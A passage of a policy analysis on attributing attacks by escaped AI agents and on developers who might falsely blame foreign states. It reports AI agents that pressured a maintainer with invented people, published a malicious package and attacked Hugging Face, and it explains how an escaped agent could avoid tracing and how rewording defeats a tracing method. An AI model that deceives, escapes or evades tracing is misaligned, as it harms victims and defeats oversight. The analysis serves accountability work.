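Several of these signs also suggest a state. One of the experts said that only a state-level attacker would normally be so thorough, and government hackers have less need of criminal markets. A victim that finds evidence of great skill but no criminal connections could reasonably suspect a government, and a dishonest developer would only have to encourage that suspicion. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that, during a test, a Claude agent had tried to get malicious code into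 an open-source project and had invented people to put pressure on the maintainer. Invented people had also been used to pressure the maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, in an attack discovered in 2024. Many researchers suspected a state was behind that attack, partly because the attacker had spent more than two years on it.

Distinguishing a developer's runaway agent from a state using the same model is even harder. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an attack in which a person gave directions and AI agents chose and carried out the individual steps. A runaway agent built on the same model could issue much the same commands. The choice of target helps somewhat, because a state picks organisations whose secrets it wants, while a runaway agent attacks whatever seems useful for its task. The best evidence is the instructions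 the model received, but the victim doesn't have them.

Bollinger and colleagues observe that investigators of such cases have to work out what happened as well as who did it. The model may have misbehaved, someone may have hijacked it, or it may have worked normally in unusual conditions. Defenders have little past data to help them tell which. One of the experts said that the teams who respond to attacks don't record whether AI was involved, because knowing doesn't help them stop the attack.

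### Which records outsiders lack

Most capable agents use a model that runs on a company's servers. The software that carries out commands may be on the user's own machine, but it sends each step of reasoning to the model's host, which can log what the model read, what it wrote and whose account paid for it. A cloud provider that rents out the computers has billing records and can see how heavily a customer uses the machines. When a developer tests its own agent, it is usually the only party with the instructions, the model's output and the test machines' logs.

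Even the company hosting the model may lack complete records. According to Bollinger and colleagues, some model companies let business customers turn off logging of the model's inputs and outputs. If a hijacked agent belonged to a customer that had done so, the only record of its instructions might be on the customer's machines.

People who can watch internet traffic could spot an unusually busy AI agent without learning who was responsible for it. One interviewee called monitoring connections to the companies that host models the "single most reliable detection strategy available today". But these connections show only that some program is using a model, which a lot of ordinary software does.

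An agent is easiest to trace soon after it escapes, because it still depends on the developer's servers and accounts. Bollinger and colleagues argue that the agent becomes harder to trace as it acquires its own infrastructure. It could pay for access to a model under a false name, or run a copy of its weights on rented computers. The developer's logs would then end at the escape, and the next victim's logs would lead back only to the rented computers.

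OpenAI's agents only partly separated their attack on Hugging Face from OpenAI's own systems. Akamai, an internet security company, notes that they took over a stranger's machine and launched the attack from there. Hugging Face still found the name of an OpenAI server.

Anthropic's agents were harder to trace in one of the three incidents the company disclosed in July. IST reports that during a hacking exercise, Claude published a malicious software package on a public registry, using an account it had opened with a free email address. The package was online for about an hour and ran on fifteen real systems. The owners of those systems could have found the package and the account, but neither would have led them to Anthropic. Anthropic found the incident by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs. If it had blamed foreign hackers or said nothing, the owners would have had little evidence that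 Anthropic was responsible.

### Tracing an agent to an account

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to link what a victim sees to the logs of the company hosting the agent's model. Suppose an agent is sending abusive messages to a shop. An authority such as the police puts a unique reference code, for example RMA-7T4Q19, in the shop's next reply. The agent passes the reply to its model, so the code ends up in the host's logs. The authority notes the time and asks each company that hosts models to search a short stretch of its logs from around then. If a company finds the code, it can identify the account the agent was using.

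In tests, exact codes worked almost perfectly if they survived routine processing and nobody tried to remove them. A malicious user can defeat them by having software reword everything before the model reads it. The authority instead counters such users by hiding several ordinary features in the text, such as an angry tone or a particular page layout, and the host looks for sessions that contain enough of them. Rewording tends to leave these features in place, and removing them can also remove information the agent needs.

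Chocron and colleagues tested this on synthetic conversations, real web pages and an agent attempting fifteen purpose-built hacking challenges. The results below are for five hidden features. A session counted as a match if the software detected at least three of them in a conversation, or at least four in the other settings.

| | Conversations | Web pages | Hacking challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
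| Marked sessions found | 96.4% | 96.9% | 96.4% |
| Found after general rewording | 83.1% | 96.2% | 92.9% |
| Found after the user rewrote every feature that might be a marker | 19.2% | 93.9% | 71.4% |
| Unmarked sessions matched by mistake | 1.5% | 10.6% | 3.6% |

Even a 3.6% error rate would produce 360 false matches alongside the real one if 10,000 hacking sessions were active in the period searched. Stricter settings, with nine hidden features and six required in a conversation, cut the error rate to 0.2%, or 20 in 10,000, but the method then found only 79% of marked conversations. The result is a list of suspects to investigate, which is much better than nothing but is not proof.

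In separate runs with more hidden features, evasion by rewriting cut the agent's success at the hacking challenges from 39% to 17% in one setting and from 31% to 9% in another. A user who knew the method well could instead drop every session that might contain a marker, but would also lose 84% of ordinary conversations.

The hacking results are the least certain, because the error rate comes from only 150 unmarked sessions and the agent used a fairly small model. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

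The method has a more basic weakness in a dispute over whether a developer is telling the truth, because it depends on each company searching its logs honestly. A developer whose own agent carried out the attack could report that it had found nothing. The method also excludes agents whose users run the model on their own computers, as a well-resourced state might. So if every company reports no match, the victim cannot tell whether a state used its own hardware or one of the companies is lying.

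A match can mislead too. It identifies an account, and hackers may have stolen that account from an innocent customer.

The method would be most useful to an honest developer that doesn't know what its agents have done. Chocron and colleagues use the Hugging Face case as their example, because Hugging Face and the agents' developer were investigating the same agents without realizing it. Any long, unique string that an agent read can serve as a marker, so a victim might not have to plant one. Hugging Face could in principle have asked model companies to search for an unusual file name from its servers.

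### A break-in and a failed training run

Suppose a developer's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a shipping company. The shipping company's logs contain the name of one of the developer's servers and the address of an online storage account. The developer says foreign hackers had taken over the server.

Outsiders can check much of this. The storage provider knows who opened the account, and the police can ask for its records. The shipping company can compare the times of the attack with when the developer says the hackers arrived. PacketSafari (2026), a network analysis firm, argues that investigators should support each step of an intrusion with exact network records rather than rely on a plausible story pieced together from alerts. The developer would have to show how the hackers got in, and it could not alter other companies' copies of the evidence.

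Suppose a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars produces a useless model. An engineer has traced the fault to a mistake in preparing the data, but the developer tells its investors that foreign saboteurs tampered with the data. The run took place in the developer's own data centre, so no outside victim or cloud provider has its own logs. Investors can ask to see the evidence, but the developer decides what to show them.

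Some invented numbers show how much the victim's logs matter. Suppose that in the break-in they have a 70% chance of exposing the lie, outside investigators and assessors have a 30% chance, and employees have a 20% chance. If these chances are independent, the lie survives only if all three fail, so the probability of exposure is

1 − (0.3 × 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.83

After the failed training run there are no victim's logs, and the probability is

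1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.44

With the earlier threshold of 0.8, the developer would on average lose by lying about the break-in but gain by lying about the training run.

A claim of foreign sabotage could also lead the government to take over the investigation. Federal investigators can demand records that investors and journalists can't, and lying to them is a crime, so officials would be more likely to catch the developer. But the public might learn less, because officials could classify the evidence and tell the victim, the developer's staff and any outside investigators not to discuss it. If secrecy halved each of the chances above, the probability of public exposure would fall to 0.50 for the break-in and 0.24 for the training run, both well below the threshold.

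Officials who discover the truth may also have reasons to keep it secret, especially if they have already accused the foreign government. A criminal referral helped delay the correction of the FCC's false claim for months, even though the case involved no classified evidence. A developer might therefore give officials an accurate account while the public still had only its original story.

### Assessors, researchers and staff

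Embedded assessors are the most promising check on a failure that has no outside victim. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees access like that of its own staff, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups can publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

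Whether such assessors would catch a false claim of sabotage depends on what they are allowed to see. Someone who studies how models behave may have no reason to read a training cluster's fault logs. Even if they did, the details that disproved the claim would probably be confidential, because those details would describe the developer's security and training methods. For example, when METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October, it thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, but readers could not examine the examples that led it to think so because they were withheld from the public version.

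The comparison with bank examiners also overstates the assessors' power. Bank examiners have legal powers and a bank can't send them away, whereas a developer can presumably stop inviting assessors in. Even so, a redacted report by someone who has seen the evidence is more credible than a press release, and a developer planning to lie would have to deceive the assessors or rely on its power to redact their report.

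Independent researchers can investigate without the developer's permission only if there are public traces, like those that let Transluce link attacks on several websites to OpenAI. A failed training run would probably leave none. Transluce is now one of OpenAI's assessors, so it will see more of the company's internal evidence, but OpenAI's redaction rules will apply to what it publishes from that work.

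Employees may be the only people who know why a training run failed. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, over their handling of sensitive information. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Outsiders can't easily tell which side is right, but an employee who read about the dispute might hesitate to tell an assessor that their company's story about a failed run was false. California's protection for employees who report dangers may not cover such a report, since a lie to investors about a failed training run isn't obviously a danger to the public.

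Governments can at least stop evidence from disappearing. IST reports that a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face intrusion. Investigators or litigants could later use those records to contradict the company, though preserving them doesn't make them public.

### When nobody knows the cause

Officials may have to decide how to respond to an incident before anyone has established its cause. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response, and tests them on ten cases. The result for each case was to escalate it, alert other countries, or discard it.

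The first criterion is whether AI helped to cause the incident. The researchers discarded an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved and because the accused already knew some toxicology. But they did not need to know who was behind an incident. When an AI agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code, they classed the case as an alert, although nobody had identified the agent's operator or model.

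Gomez and colleagues deliberately left out the attacker's intent, because officials can rarely determine it early on. They point out that international health rules likewise require countries to report certain outbreaks whether they are natural or deliberate. Leaving out intent would make it less useful for a developer whose agent had attacked someone to claim that a foreign government had directed the agent, because the claim would not remove the case from the process.

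A developer could deny that AI was involved and say that human hackers had carried out the whole attack. Officials who could not confirm otherwise might then discard the case. The criteria call for immediate escalation when someone steals model weights, but read strictly, they could exclude a theft by human spies at the first test. A category for cases awaiting evidence would reduce the risk of discarding such cases.

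The researchers recognise that those who need the evidence mostly don't have it. Developers can usually see a dangerous event first but have the least incentive to report it, while those who could assess the harm often don't know the event happened. Gomez and Machado separately stress, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, that such criteria work only if it is clear who has which data at each point.

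### How a rival government might react

A government that mistakes an AI agent's attack for a state's may retaliate. NonZero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*, a newsletter essay from July 2026, describes a scenario in which a group with no state backing uses an AI agent to shut down part of the American power grid. Politicians hostile to China blame Beijing on circumstantial evidence, and the president orders an attack on Chinese grids. China responds, and the conflict eventually becomes a war. The essay presents this as unlikely within a year or two but serious enough to prepare for.

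Shashank Joshi of The Economist replied that Washington was unlikely to blame China wrongly for such an attack, and that governments have usually kept cyber retaliation limited. A well-known figure in AI policy, unnamed in the essay, said that officials "wouldn't jump to a conclusion" about whether China or a rogue AI was responsible. NonZero answers that both replies assume a president who appoints capable intelligence officials and listens to them. No state is known to have retaliated over a mistaken hacking claim, which supports Joshi, although most past attacks did much less damage than a blackout would.

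Stella Biderman, who runs the AI research group EleutherAI, told The Washington Post that if a Chinese model had broken into Hugging Face, "it would be considered an act of cyberwarfare". China might reach the same conclusion if an American developer's agent broke into a Chinese company. The developer could truthfully say that the agent had escaped, but the proof would be in the logs of an American company that has worked with the American government. Chinese officials would have little reason to trust those logs unless someone they accepted as neutral could examine the originals.

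In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, written mainly at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) warn that AI could make it impossible to attribute some attacks confidently. That would weaken deterrence, which depends on attackers expecting to be caught. They add that threats may have no effect on an AI agent outside human control. Retaliating against the country it came from might not stop the agent, and would punish a government that hadn't ordered the attack. A government that had ordered an attack could also exploit this uncertainty by blaming an escaped agent and refusing to release the logs.
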